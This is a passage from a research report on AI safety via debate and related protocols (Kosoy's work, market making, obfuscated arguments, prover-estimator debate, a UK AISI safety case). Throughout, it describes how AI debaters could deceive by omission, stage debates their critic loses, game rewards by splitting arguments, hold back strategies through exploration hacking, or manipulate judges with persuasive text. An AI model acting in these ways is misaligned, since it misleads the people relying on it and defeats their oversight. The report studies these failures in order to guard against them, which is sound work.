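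An engineer would struggle to remember the full rule, though, and simpler rules do worse. If the opponent only has to reply from the same group as the advocate's argument, the engineer makes seven mistakes, compared with four under the best rule without an opponent. When time is this short, an opponent helps only if the judge applies the right rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate that produces no mistakes. The advocate names three points that it says are adequate, without proving any of them, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them is not. If at least three points are adequate, the advocate can name three of those, and the opponent cannot prove any of them inadequate. If fewer than three are adequate, any list of three must include an inadequate one, which the opponent can expose. As with the prime numbers, one side makes a claim about the whole case and the other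 may attack any part of it.

This rule deals with omission more directly than an exchange of single arguments does. An AI can write a one-sided diary without saying anything false. Under this rule, it must claim that enough of the facts support its side, and the opponent can disprove a false claim with one fact.

### What debate removes

Each of these results depends on assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the length of the debate.

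| Result | Debaters | Judge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Have unlimited computing power and play optimally | Checks the final step without error | The number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question |
| Kovařík and Carey | Know every fact and reveal only true ones | Updates correctly on what they reveal | Each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts |
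| Milgrom and Roberts | Have sufficiently opposed interests and can prove what they report | May be naive, but can verify the reports | The parties have room to disclose what matters |
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Know all five facts and prove only true ones | Applies a rule chosen in advance | Two arguments in total, so some mistakes remain |

Suppose the opponent knows everything the advocate knows, is allowed to say it, and has enough time to do so, and the judge weighs both sides' arguments correctly. Then an AI advocate cannot win by leaving out a counterargument that would have changed the judge's decision, because the opponent would supply it. This removes the part of the omission problem that Kosoy described, in which the AI could have given the counterargument but chose not to.

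A debate does not guarantee that the engineer hears every counterargument. If the site is good overall but its access road floods each spring, neither debater might mention the flooding, because it would not change who wins. The engineer would then be right to approve the site, but might build the reactor without fixing the road. Debating a broader question, such as how best to build the reactor, would help, because an opponent could then win by proposing the same plan with a raised road.

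Debate also cannot supply counterarguments that Kosoy's limit forbids, such as the one about corrosion in the cooling pipes, if the opponent has to obey the limit too.

The engineer might not see a debate. Irving and colleagues use debates to train the AI, and say that after training it is enough for the AI to state its answer. An engineer who received only that answer would have to trust that training had taught the AI to propose plans that could withstand an opponent's arguments. The engineer could ask for the full debate before starting work on a reactor.

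## Can one AI give both sides without an opponent?

Kosoy published her own remedy in August 2019. It keeps a single AI giving the advice, as in Learning by Teaching (LBT), but changes what the AI assumes about the person it is learning from. Debate appears only in that assumption, which describes the conditions under which people choose well.

### What the AI assumes about the person

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where an AI infers someone's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes that the person acts nearly optimally for those goals. The original LBT assumes that the person does so when receiving optimal advice. Kosoy's revision assumes that the person does so after seeing a debate between two agents, at least one of which gives optimal advice. She thought that "optimal" could probably be relaxed, so that the AI is guaranteed to do as well as the person would under those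 conditions, even if that isn't optimal.

The person reads this debate through the same channel that carries ordinary advice, so one AI can write both parts.

Suppose an operator has always built reactors inland. The AI thinks it equally likely that the operator cares most about cheap power, which would make a river site best, or about the safety of the town downstream, which would make an inland site best. In fact the operator cares about the town. The AI gives ten arguments for the river, all of which a human advisor could have given, and the operator builds beside rivers from then on. (Kosoy gave no numbers for this either, so those below are invented.)

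The original LBT treats this lasting change as a sign of useful advice. Suppose the AI therefore expects 95% of operators who want cheap power to switch, but only 5% of those who care about the town. When this operator switches, the AI becomes 95% sure that the operator wants cheap power. If one-sided advice in fact sways nine out of ten operators who care about the town, the AI will be wrong about nine out of ten of them. Strictly, the original assumption covers only optimal advice, not how people react to bad advice.

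Under the revised assumption, the AI has no reason to trust a switch made after one-sided advice. It can suppose that 90% of operators who care about the town would switch too, so a switch raises its confidence that the operator wants cheap power only from 50% to 51%. To learn more, it has to write a debate in which one side argues for the river and the other for an inland site, so that one side gives the right advice whatever the operator wants. If people then choose correctly 95% of the time, an operator who cares about the town will probably choose inland, and the AI will become 95% sure of what the operator wants.

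The AI therefore has a reason to mention the flood records, because the operator's choice reveals very little without them. This gives it an incentive to present both sides even without an opponent.

That reason holds only while the AI is unsure. Kosoy's assumption requires good advice from just one side, so an AI that is confident the operator wants cheap power can write a strong case for the river and a weak one for building inland. This does no harm if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, neither side gives good advice, and the operator doesn't see the flood records when they are most needed. An opponent rewarded for winning would make the strongest case for building inland, however confident the other AI was.

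### One AI in place of several

Kosoy argued more generally that for any protocol P that uses several AIs, there is a protocol Q with one AI that works about as well, and she presented her remedy as an example. Her proof sketch supposes that somebody has proved P safe and effective under assumptions X. A designer can then build a single AI whose prior, meaning its beliefs before it observes anything, includes X. This AI can work out that simulating P would go well, so it will do something else only if that would go even better under X.

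If V(s) is the value that the AI expects from strategy s given X, the strategy it chooses, s*, satisfies

V(s*) ≥ V(simulate P).

This holds if the AI can simulate P and if V measures what P was meant to achieve. But V is an average, while the proof about P may have given a guarantee for every case. Suppose ten possible operators all satisfy X, and a real debate would score 0.9 out of 1 with each of them. Another strategy scores 1 with nine operators and 0.1 with the tenth, for an average of 0.91. The single AI prefers this strategy, even though it serves the tenth operator far worse than the debate would have.

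Kosoy's later theory could avoid this problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an infra-Bayesian agent as, in effect, playing against an adversary called Murphy. The agent looks for the strategy with the best worst case, so it would compare 0.9 with 0.1 and choose the debate.

False assumptions are harder to get around. Both protocols lose their guarantee if X is false, but two AIs rewarded for beating each other will still raise objections. The single AI may drop any part of the debate that would be unnecessary if X were true. Suppose X includes the claim that the engineer reads everything and weighs it equally well in any order. The AI then has no reason to alternate between the two sides and might put all ten arguments for the reactor first. A real engineer may stop reading after seven. In a real debate the two sides take turns, so an engineer who stopped early would still have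 seen arguments from both.

So somebody would have to check whether X is true of real people. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy expects that checking such assumptions may require knowledge from other fields, including cognitive science.

### What training would produce

The proof sketch also assumes the AI reasons from its prior as designed, and nobody knows how to write X into a language model. Developers choose examples and rewards, and the model learns whatever behaviour the rewards favour. Suppose they have one model write both sides and reward it when the engineer approves the plan. The model will get more reward when a feeble critic loses than when the critic brings up the flood records, so it will learn to stage debates that the critic loses.

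Rewarding each side only for winning avoids this, even if both debaters are copies of one model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) sets up debates this way, with one debater defending the correct answer to a question about a story and the other the most tempting wrong answer. A model trained this way could later write both sides by itself, but it would have learned to raise strong objections by facing an opponent.

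Even with real opponents, developers may fail to produce the incentives they intended. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents in a debate between provers and an estimator. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Developers have even less reason to expect a trained model to have an incentive that comes only from assumptions they hoped it would hold.

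### When at least one side is honest

Kosoy also described debate as an unusual kind of interactive proof. In an ordinary interactive proof, a concept from computer science, a prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may be able to convince it of a false one. In Kosoy's "debate proof system", there are two provers, and the verifier must reach the right conclusion if at least one of them is honest, with no guarantee if both are dishonest.

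The advisor needs a different standard from the one for ordinary proofs, because omitted facts can't undermine a proof. Once a verifier has checked an exam timetable for clashes, no further fact can change the result. But ten true reasons for a reactor may support building it only until somebody mentions the flood records, and the advocate can hardly write anything that proves there are no such records.

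In a debate, the opponent's silence can replace such a proof, but only if the opponent would have raised a decisive objection if there were one. If two AIs have agreed to hide the flood records, the engineer can't treat their silence as evidence that no such objection exists.

When one AI writes both sides, a dishonest AI can be dishonest on both, and Kosoy's standard guarantees nothing in that case. The standard therefore cannot protect the engineer from an AI that is trying to deceive. But the AI in Kosoy's scheme is supposed to be trying to serve the person it advises. She was addressing the danger that it might mislead someone because it has misunderstood what they want. For that problem, the important question is how well people choose after reading a good debate, which the revised assumption addresses.

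### An explanation and its refutation

In a later proposal, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, Kosoy had a single AI argue explicitly against its own explanations. The AI learns what its user knows and values by asking questions in a formal language that can describe the world, the user's values, and ways something might manipulate the user. Few people could read such questions unaided, so the AI attaches an annotation in which it puts the question into ordinary words and tries to convince the user that the wording is accurate. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation, and answers the question if they can.

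Suppose the formal question asks whether the engineer would accept a site with a 1% chance of flooding *each year*, but the annotation mentions only "a 1% chance of flooding". Over fifty years, the chance of at least one flood is about 39%. The engineer says yes, and the AI learns something false about how much risk the engineer will tolerate. To prevent this, Kosoy proposes that the AI write a second text that tries to refute the annotation. Here, it would point out that the annotation left out "each year". When the user asks a question in ordinary language, the AI likewise translates it into the formal language and argues both for and against its translation.

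This is easier than giving both sides of the case for a reactor, since the only dispute is whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the AI still needs a reason to write a good refutation. Kosoy suggested that a Bayesian account might justify this part of the design, but she didn't work it out. The account would treat each argument as evidence and a biased set of arguments as selective evidence.

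Other parts of the design would also help against omission. The AI asks for a binding answer only when it is about to do something irreversible, so the user has as long as possible to think of objections. If the user changes their mind, the AI gives more weight to the later answer. Kosoy added quantilization to guard against manipulative questions, assuming that a useful question takes much less searching to find than a malicious one.

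She also wanted a bound on the AI's "dangerousness", a guarantee that running the AI does not make things worse than leaving it off. She wrote that this bound seems infeasible if debate is a necessary part of the scheme. The AI can become certain of how the user would answer a question, but it can't be certain that no rebuttal would change the answer, because it would have to rule out every possible rebuttal. The same is true when two AIs debate, although the opponent is at least rewarded for looking for a rebuttal.

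### What Kosoy kept

Kosoy later combined debate with quantilization in a protocol she called autocalibrated quantilized debate. She thought the biggest concern about ordinary debate was that a superintelligent AI might find words that stop the judge from reasoning at all, and a counterargument can't help a judge in that state. Quantilization would make the AI unlikely to produce such words. For protocols of this kind, she considered a base distribution that favours simple outputs, with limits set to mimic those of human thought. This resembles the diary's limit, but it replaces what one advisor could have written with something closer to what any human mind could produce.

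By 2023, debate had a minor place in her work. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists it among several protocols that her theory might help to analyse. In Physicalist Superimitation, the protocol the paper develops at most length, the AI works out the user's goals and pursues them directly, without depending on people to understand its plans. It infers those goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change what they want. An AI following this protocol could not repeat the mistake in the earlier example, where the AI talked an operator into liking rivers and then took this for the operator's real preference. But the protocol doesn't require anyone to read a case for the reactor, so there may be nobody to notice if the AI has misjudged the operator's goals. Kosoy describes the protocol as informal and the case for it as speculative.

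She returned to persuasion in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, which lists commitments for a project that builds an aligned superintelligence. One is to use superhuman persuasion only to argue for valid conclusions with valid arguments, without going against the interests of the person being persuaded. The rule doesn't require the AI to mention the other side. It would forbid ten true arguments for a bad site, because the conclusion is false. It could permit Anna's one-sided case to Bob, if she is right and it doesn't harm him.

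To follow the rule, the AI must also know which conclusions are valid, so an AI that is wrong about the site could break the rule without realising. A person's interests are hard to judge too. One commenter described a North Korean soldier whom an AI could persuade either to leave for the West, probably for a bad job, or to stay loyal and raise his children in North Korea, and asked what rules Kosoy would suggest.

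### Rewarding a change of mind

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a different way for one AI to argue both sides. It uses two models, but only one argues. The other predicts what a human reader will think about a question at the end of the process. The arguing model writes whatever will move the reader furthest from that prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. After training, the developers discard the arguing model and use the predictor to answer questions.

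In the reactor example, the predictor starts at 50%. Early in training, it follows the engineer. The arguing model presents all ten favourable considerations at once, and the engineer and the predictor go up to 99.9%. The model now gains most by bringing them back down, so the same model presents the ten opposing considerations and they return to 50%. No arguments remain that would move them. With practice, the predictor learns to answer 50% from the start.

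The arguing model is rewarded for changing the prediction in either direction, so it has no incentive to protect the case it has just made. It could get more reward on the next turn by presenting any strong argument it left out. Unlike Kosoy's remedy, this directly rewards a trained model for exposing omissions.

Hubinger compares the arrangement to a prediction market in which a trader can affect the outcome. If a share that pays $1 for "yes" costs 50 cents, a trader who can raise the probability of "yes" to 99.9% can nearly double their money by buying shares first. If the price is already 99.9 cents, the trader does better to buy "no" shares and then argue for "no". A stable price suggests that no available argument would move opinion much further.

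A model that plans ahead could exploit the reward by alternating between single arguments for and against the site. It would move the engineer from 50% to 67% and back ten times, for a total of about 333 percentage points, compared with about 100 for presenting each side all at once. If the process stopped after five turns, the engineer would be at 67% with fifteen arguments unheard. Paul Christiano had rejected an earlier proposal by Katja Grace, which rewarded a liar for changing someone's mind, because the liar could split information into tiny pieces in this way. Hubinger's scheme therefore requires a *myopic* model, one that tries to do well only on the current turn. He sees this as an advantage over debate because it should be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

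A commenter objected that market making requires more of the reader than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but the reader in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone. Suppose the task is to add a thousand numbers and each argument can cover only two of them. Debaters can split the list repeatedly and settle a dispute in about ten steps, while the reader needs about a thousand arguments. Hubinger replied that the arguing model could cite the predictor's own answers for each half of the list. If the predictor is right about short lists, it can learn to be right about longer ones.

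The commenter answered that such citations could be circular. The arguing model might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that by citing its belief that 8 − 5 = 2. Sums have obvious smaller parts that a person can check, but it is much less clear how to break a question about a reactor into smaller parts.

The commenter also doubted that training would settle on the truth. In the commenter's example, 80 of 100 coins landed heads, and the arguing model may reveal only five. The reader counts each unseen coin as half a head, so their estimate starts at 50 and can't rise above 52.5. The arguing model also has an incentive to stay unpredictable. If the predictor gave the final answer correctly from the start, the arguing model would get no reward, but it can keep getting rewarded by revealing coins at random. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic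 model would take the predictor as it is, without considering how its own behavior affects what the predictor learns. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether his methods for training such a model would work.

Few experiments have tested any of this. Holmes built a toy version for a 2024 course, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, and found that openly available language models could play the roles. He left out the training and did not evaluate whether the method works. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models trade with one another by presenting evidence and updating a shared probability. The price reflects the models' collective belief, whereas Hubinger's predictor is meant to find what a person would believe after hearing every argument.

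Market making should probably be combined with Kosoy's limit. The arguing model in market making looks for whatever text changes the reader's view most, which might be the kind of persuasive near-nonsense the limit is meant to exclude. If the model could use only arguments from the advisor's argument space, it would still be rewarded for bringing up the flood records.

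## When does debate fail to close the gap?

A debate makes up for a missing counterargument only if the opponent can find it, is allowed to use it and has a reason to, and the judge then gives it proper weight. Any of these conditions can fail. One such failure appeared in trials with human debaters, and it can happen even when the opponent knows that the other side is wrong.

### A faulty step that nobody can find

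In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They fixed several problems, including one close to Kosoy's objection. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the honest debater, who had to pick a single claim to dispute, had no way to point this out. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters also dispute whether the claims as a whole supported the answer. They found no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the faulty step.

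In the earlier example about counting primes, the liar lost because the opponent could count the primes in each half and trace the exaggeration to smaller and smaller ranges. Barnes and Christiano describe a question on which this fails. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a feasible time. A liar who says that it is prime can split this into two claims, that there are no factors in the lower part of the range and that there are none in the upper part. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one to dispute would be able to factor the number.

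The liar can also make this complaint about the opponent's argument. When the opponent presents a proof that the quick test works, the liar replies that one of its steps must be wrong, without saying which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each side says the other's contains an error without identifying it. The judge is unlikely to learn which side is right by checking a step, because every step in the honest argument and almost every step in the dishonest one is correct.

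The same thing could happen at the reactor. Suppose the site will stay dry only if all 1,000 sections of an embankment are sound, and one is weak. The opponent has learned from the records of thousands of rivers that this embankment will fail, but it can't turn that experience into steps the engineer could check, and it doesn't know which section is weak. The advocate says every section is sound. The engineer has time to inspect only one, and the opponent has to choose it more or less at random, so the advocate wins 999 debates out of 1,000.

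If the engineer sided with the opponent whenever it insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, a lying opponent could defeat any long, true argument by insisting on one. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments about the physics problems and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably too demanding.

The problem is less serious if an argument can survive a few mistakes. If the site would flood only when at least 200 of the 1,000 sections were weak, the engineer could inspect 14 at random and have about a 96% chance of finding a weak one whenever the site was unsafe. If a single weak section could cause a flood, and there was only one, the engineer would need to inspect 950 for a similar chance. Barnes and Christiano therefore suggest trusting an argument only if it is small enough to search or would stay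 correct unless it had many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

A liar can also create this situation on purpose. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the liar picks a related claim that would be true about half the time if the liar's answer were wrong. The liar asserts this claim and that it implies the answer, then defends each statement in the same way. Ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, of which perhaps only one is false. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

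Kosoy's limit would probably not stop this. The recipe uses claims that sound like an honest debater's, so the advisor might well have written each of them.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with obfuscation by making the advocate write out the whole argument. Their basic protocol has three moves:

1. The advocate states an answer and writes out all the reasoning behind it, in steps that a person could judge.
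2. The opponent points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

At the embankment, the advocate would have to produce an inspection report for every section. The opponent reads all 1,000 reports and points to the one that describes a crack. The opponent does about as much work as the advocate, while the engineer reads only one report.

The theorem covers any answer that a person could verify by checking T steps. An honest debater can win with only slightly more than T steps of work, on the order of T × log T, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. In Irving and colleagues' original result, the honest debater could have unlimited computing power too.

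People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version in which the advocate predicts how likely a person is to agree with each step. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The advocate leaves one out and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would see a flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the question goes to raters, and the advocate wins only if about three-quarters of them see a flaw.

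This version assumes that small errors in the predictions cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. If no prediction is off by more than δ, the probability of reaching a given conclusion can change by at most K × δ, for some modest number K. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with K at 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The figure comes from constants chosen to make a proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer.

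The caffeine example also suggests a way to catch omissions. The instructions specify which studies belong in the review, so leaving one out is a step the opponent can challenge. The same would work for the diary if the engineer could list in advance everything an account of a site must cover. Without such a list, the opponent can't point to a faulty step in ten true reasons for a reactor.

Debate's main limitation is that someone must be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. An AI may instead have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of data. If it settles a question in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers having the advocate explain only one of the AI's steps, chosen by the opponent, which would reduce the total to about 2,000. But the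 opponent has to know which step to pick, and the advocate can rely on steps whose truth neither AI can determine, so the obfuscation problem returns.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 how few bits of a debate the judge has to read, but their result doesn't help with this because it assumes all-powerful debaters, who could always find the faulty step.

### Making the advocate find the error

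*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shifts the burden of finding mistakes from the opponent to the advocate. The opponent only estimates how likely each part of the advocate's argument is to be true, and the advocate has to find a mistake in those estimates. If neither can find a mistake, the opponent wins.

The advocate is called the prover and the opponent the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

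1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

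The prover says whether the estimator's number is too high or too low. It gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right, and loses if it is wrong. The estimator's numbers must also be consistent from one round to the next, because the prover can win points by predicting an inconsistency. Later rounds count for more, so a truthful prover that catches the estimator's mistake late can recover its earlier losses.

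Suppose again that one of the 1,000 sections is weak and neither AI knows which. The prover claims the embankment is sound and splits it into ten stretches. The estimator is sure the embankment will fail, and gives each stretch a 90% chance of being sound. The prover picks one stretch and claims 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the stretch is sound and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it contains the weak section and the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing, and splitting the stretch further doesn't help unless it knows where the weak section is.

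The theorem shows that a truthful prover can earn at least a certain minimum reward on average against any estimator, if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. It also shows that for any prover strategy, some estimator holds the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by how often the prover is right. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more, provided each claim splits into only a few subclaims. The computing power needed rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, and ten of them already contribute a factor of about a billion.

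Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug found that it works, and the question is what the majority found. The answer changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, so ρ = 4. For the embankment, one bad stretch out of ten is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ = 10.

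With d rounds, the minimum reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), and training needs roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. Three ten-way splits (ρ = 10, d = 3) reach a single section of the embankment, so a prover defending a *sound* embankment would need about 1,000 debates, which is no better than inspecting sections at random. If ρ were 2, three rounds would need about eight debates.

Instability doesn't help a false claim get accepted, because the estimator can still win. But the protocol also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. Safety arguments may often be unstable, because one failed part can be enough to cause an accident.

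An earlier preprint of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the version dated July 2026 corrects. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one with an algorithm that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. Guan and Hou's training runs, described earlier, used this kind of debate and still produced misaligned incentives.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges as a limitation that its protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments found in ordinary debate. This is a further drawback for Kosoy's purposes, because the engineer would learn that the estimator doubts the site but would not hear about the flood records. The theorem also covers only questions whose answers have proofs that a person could check with enough time, and such a proof holds whatever other facts are left out.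 The protocol guards better against long, flawed arguments than against short, true, one-sided ones.

### Must the debaters obey the advisor's limit?

Kosoy suggested adding ideas from debate to the diary, but she did not say whether both debaters would have to stay within the advisor's argument space. Neither she nor the work on debate described so far resolves this conflict, so the cases and intermediate rules in this part are original to this report.

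If both AIs must obey the limit, the opponent can't explain the chemistry of how river sediment will corrode the cooling pipes, so the engineer still gives the reactor even odds of failing, when it is certain to fail.

An AI that searches for a bad plan whose flaw the engineer could not have pointed out in an argument would also defeat this opponent, no matter how well the opponent does against bad plans chosen at random.

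Suppose neither AI has to obey the limit. The opponent explains the chemistry, and if this evidence is worth 1,000 to 1, the engineer correctly ends at 1,000 to 1 against the site. But the advocate can search through every possible text, including texts that no person would write. Suppose it finds a passage that contains no reasons but multiplies the engineer's odds in favour of the site by 10,000. The engineer then ends at 10 to 1 in favour. The opponent can warn the engineer about the passage, but this helps only if the engineer can still weigh a warning. The opponent can also use a similar passage of its own, but then the decision depends on which AI is better at finding them.

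Nobody has shown that such passages exist. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the AI's advantage over expert humans seemed to come mostly from writing more, and an equal length limit for both debaters would remove most of that. Open debate with short turns may therefore be better for systems like those. It becomes riskier as AIs get better at modelling their readers, which is what worried Kosoy.

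**Small steps.** A compromise is to allow a new argument if the debater can break it into steps that the advisor could have written. The opponent could then explain the corrosion in thirty steps, including what the sediment contains, what that substance does to steel, and how thick the pipes are. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly has a person judge the small steps behind an answer that only the AI knows. Judging a step is easier than writing it, so the paper's standard would admit more arguments than Kosoy's.

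The rule depends on what counts as a step. The engineer could have typed any single letter, so if letters were steps, every text would pass. Each step should at least be a claim that someone can judge true or false without reading the rest. The designer could send each step to a different engineer, so that the AI couldn't gradually manipulate any one of them. But if each engineer has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a true step, all thirty steps of a true argument will be accepted only about 74% of the time. Longer true arguments are rejected more often, and a lying debater could hide a false step in a long argument. Someone must also judge whether thirty true steps justify the conclusion, and a one-sided selection of steps could again mislead that person.

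**A freer opponent.** The designer could instead apply the limit only to the advocate. The opponent could then explain the corrosion. If it misused this freedom, the engineer would usually end up rejecting a good plan, which is often less harmful than approving a bad one because the engineer can reconsider later. But rejecting a plan to repair a failing dam could be disastrous. The advocate might also have a good answer to the objection, such as a coating that protects the pipes, but be unable to explain it within the limit. And an engineer manipulated by the opponent may go on to make other bad decisions.

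**Asking for a test.** An objection the engineer could never have written may still point to a test the engineer could have suggested. The opponent can say, without using any chemistry, "Leave a piece of the pipe in river water for a month and weigh it." An engineer could easily have written that, so even a strict limit would allow it. To stop an opponent from demanding endless tests, the rules could allow only one and make the opponent lose if the pipe passes. Allowing a test request keeps the protection against inhuman persuasion and removes part of the problem with forbidden objections. This works only where a test is quick, cheap and safe, so it would help less with a danger that takes thirty years to appear.

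### When neither debater raises the objection

Using two copies of one model keeps the debaters equally strong, but it gives them the same gaps in knowledge. If a well-meaning advocate proposes a reactor because it doesn't know about the corrosion, its copy probably doesn't either. The copy can still find some flaws that the advocate missed, because it is rewarded for looking for them. But debate mainly gets an AI to reveal what it knows, so it can't bring out facts that neither debater knows. An opponent trained on different data might do better.

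A more worrying case is Kosoy's omission problem on both sides, where both debaters know about the flood records and neither mentions them. Rewarding each debater for beating the other is meant to prevent this, but training can only reinforce what a model tries, so if neither ever brings up the records, neither learns that doing so would win. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term *exploration hacking* for cases where a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. One of its examples is a model that withholds good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

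One proposed check is to keep the advocate fixed and train the opponent further against it. If the advocate's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back a much better strategy. Another is to estimate how much reward a trusted model can find by trying many different responses. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

Another approach uses no opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate needs two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They design proofs in which one untrusted AI convinces a much weaker checker that it has carried out a long computation correctly, even if the computation relies on human judgements. The checker examines only a few of those judgements. In their most efficient version for this setting, the number is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of judgements that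 could change without affecting the result.

An AI can't cheat this checker by arranging to lose to a partner, because there is no partner. But the method works only if the computation's result stays correct when some answers are wrong, which is true of the drug review but not the embankment. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That would correct careless inspections, but the site would still be safe only if every section were sound. They also cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation that relies on such judgements. Someone must also specify the computation, including what the AI must look at, before checking the AI's proof can expose an omission.

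### A judge with a systematic bias

Debate can fail even when the opponent raises the right objection, because the judge may undervalue it. In an earlier example, the flood records divided the odds by 1,000, so that all twenty considerations gave odds of 500 to 1 against the site. Suppose the engineer judging the debate has never seen a flood and ignores the records. The engineer then counts ten considerations in favour of the site and nine against, and ends at odds of 2 to 1 in favour, even though the opponent left nothing out.

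Training would make this worse. An opponent that never wins by mentioning floods will learn to argue something else, so a later judge who would have taken the flood records seriously might not hear about them.

Random mistakes by judges matter less than systematic ones, because they should cancel out over many debates. Developers could look for systematic mistakes by comparing judges' decisions with known answers in a field such as mathematics, but a judge who is reliable in mathematics may not be reliable about floods. UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. It expects good human input to be one of the hardest things to secure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee can hold if a judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

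### What a developer would have to defend

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of one based on debate. In it, an AI company uses a system internally for AI research. The system runs in an offline data centre for about twelve hours and does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends out a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements and assumes the system is not extremely superhuman.

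The developer would have to defend four main claims.

| Claim | Support | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by playing differently | A proof that suitable debaters exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Evidence that ordinary training finds this equilibrium, and a way to rule out exploration hacking |
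| At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction ε of cases | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one covering every argument and counterargument | Evidence that the arguments are stable, and that the judges have no serious systematic bias |
| The error rate stays below ε once the system is in use | Continued training by debate during use | A way to keep this guarantee where a few mistakes could do great harm |
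| A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, regular resets, and repeated debates about each finished paper | Assurance against harm that builds up slowly or through coordination between runs |

The theorems describe debaters that are already playing well, so it matters which equilibrium training reaches. When training stops producing improvements, the debaters may have reached only a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. For example, two AIs that never mention flood records may look as if they have finished learning. UK AISI left blank the evidence for its supporting claims that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium and that the arguments are stable. It also relied on prover-estimator debate before anyone had published the protocol, and the July 2026 correction shows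 why such a proof needs checking.

Even the exhaustive debate might not find the truth. Some things may be knowable only from experience with many examples, not through step-by-step proof. A debater might also change a word's meaning between parts of an argument, so that each part looks correct to a judge who sees only that part. Questioning separate copies of the debater could expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no such step.

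The fourth claim shows how narrow the setting is. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are mistakes, or about ten. UK AISI treats each mistake as if a highly competent schemer had chosen it, so the run is safe only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten bad actions. UK AISI also lists the risk that the system includes statements that are "subtly misleading but not technically false" and that the judges don't catch. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for such statements to build up over time, but it doesn't make any one paper less misleading.

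UK AISI concludes that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques", and it is not confident that further research will fill the gaps. Even if it did, the sketch would not cover the reactor. A single mistake is enough to get the wrong site approved, and nobody can undo the damage to the river afterwards. Kosoy designed her proposals for such traps, whereas this safety case works only where a few mistakes can't lead to one.

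## Does debate beat one-sided advice in experiments?

Human judges have usually answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advisor defend a single answer. In the main study with human debaters, the difference was ten percentage points. Results with AI debaters and AI judges are more mixed. None of the experiments limited an AI to arguments its judge could have written.

### How the comparison works

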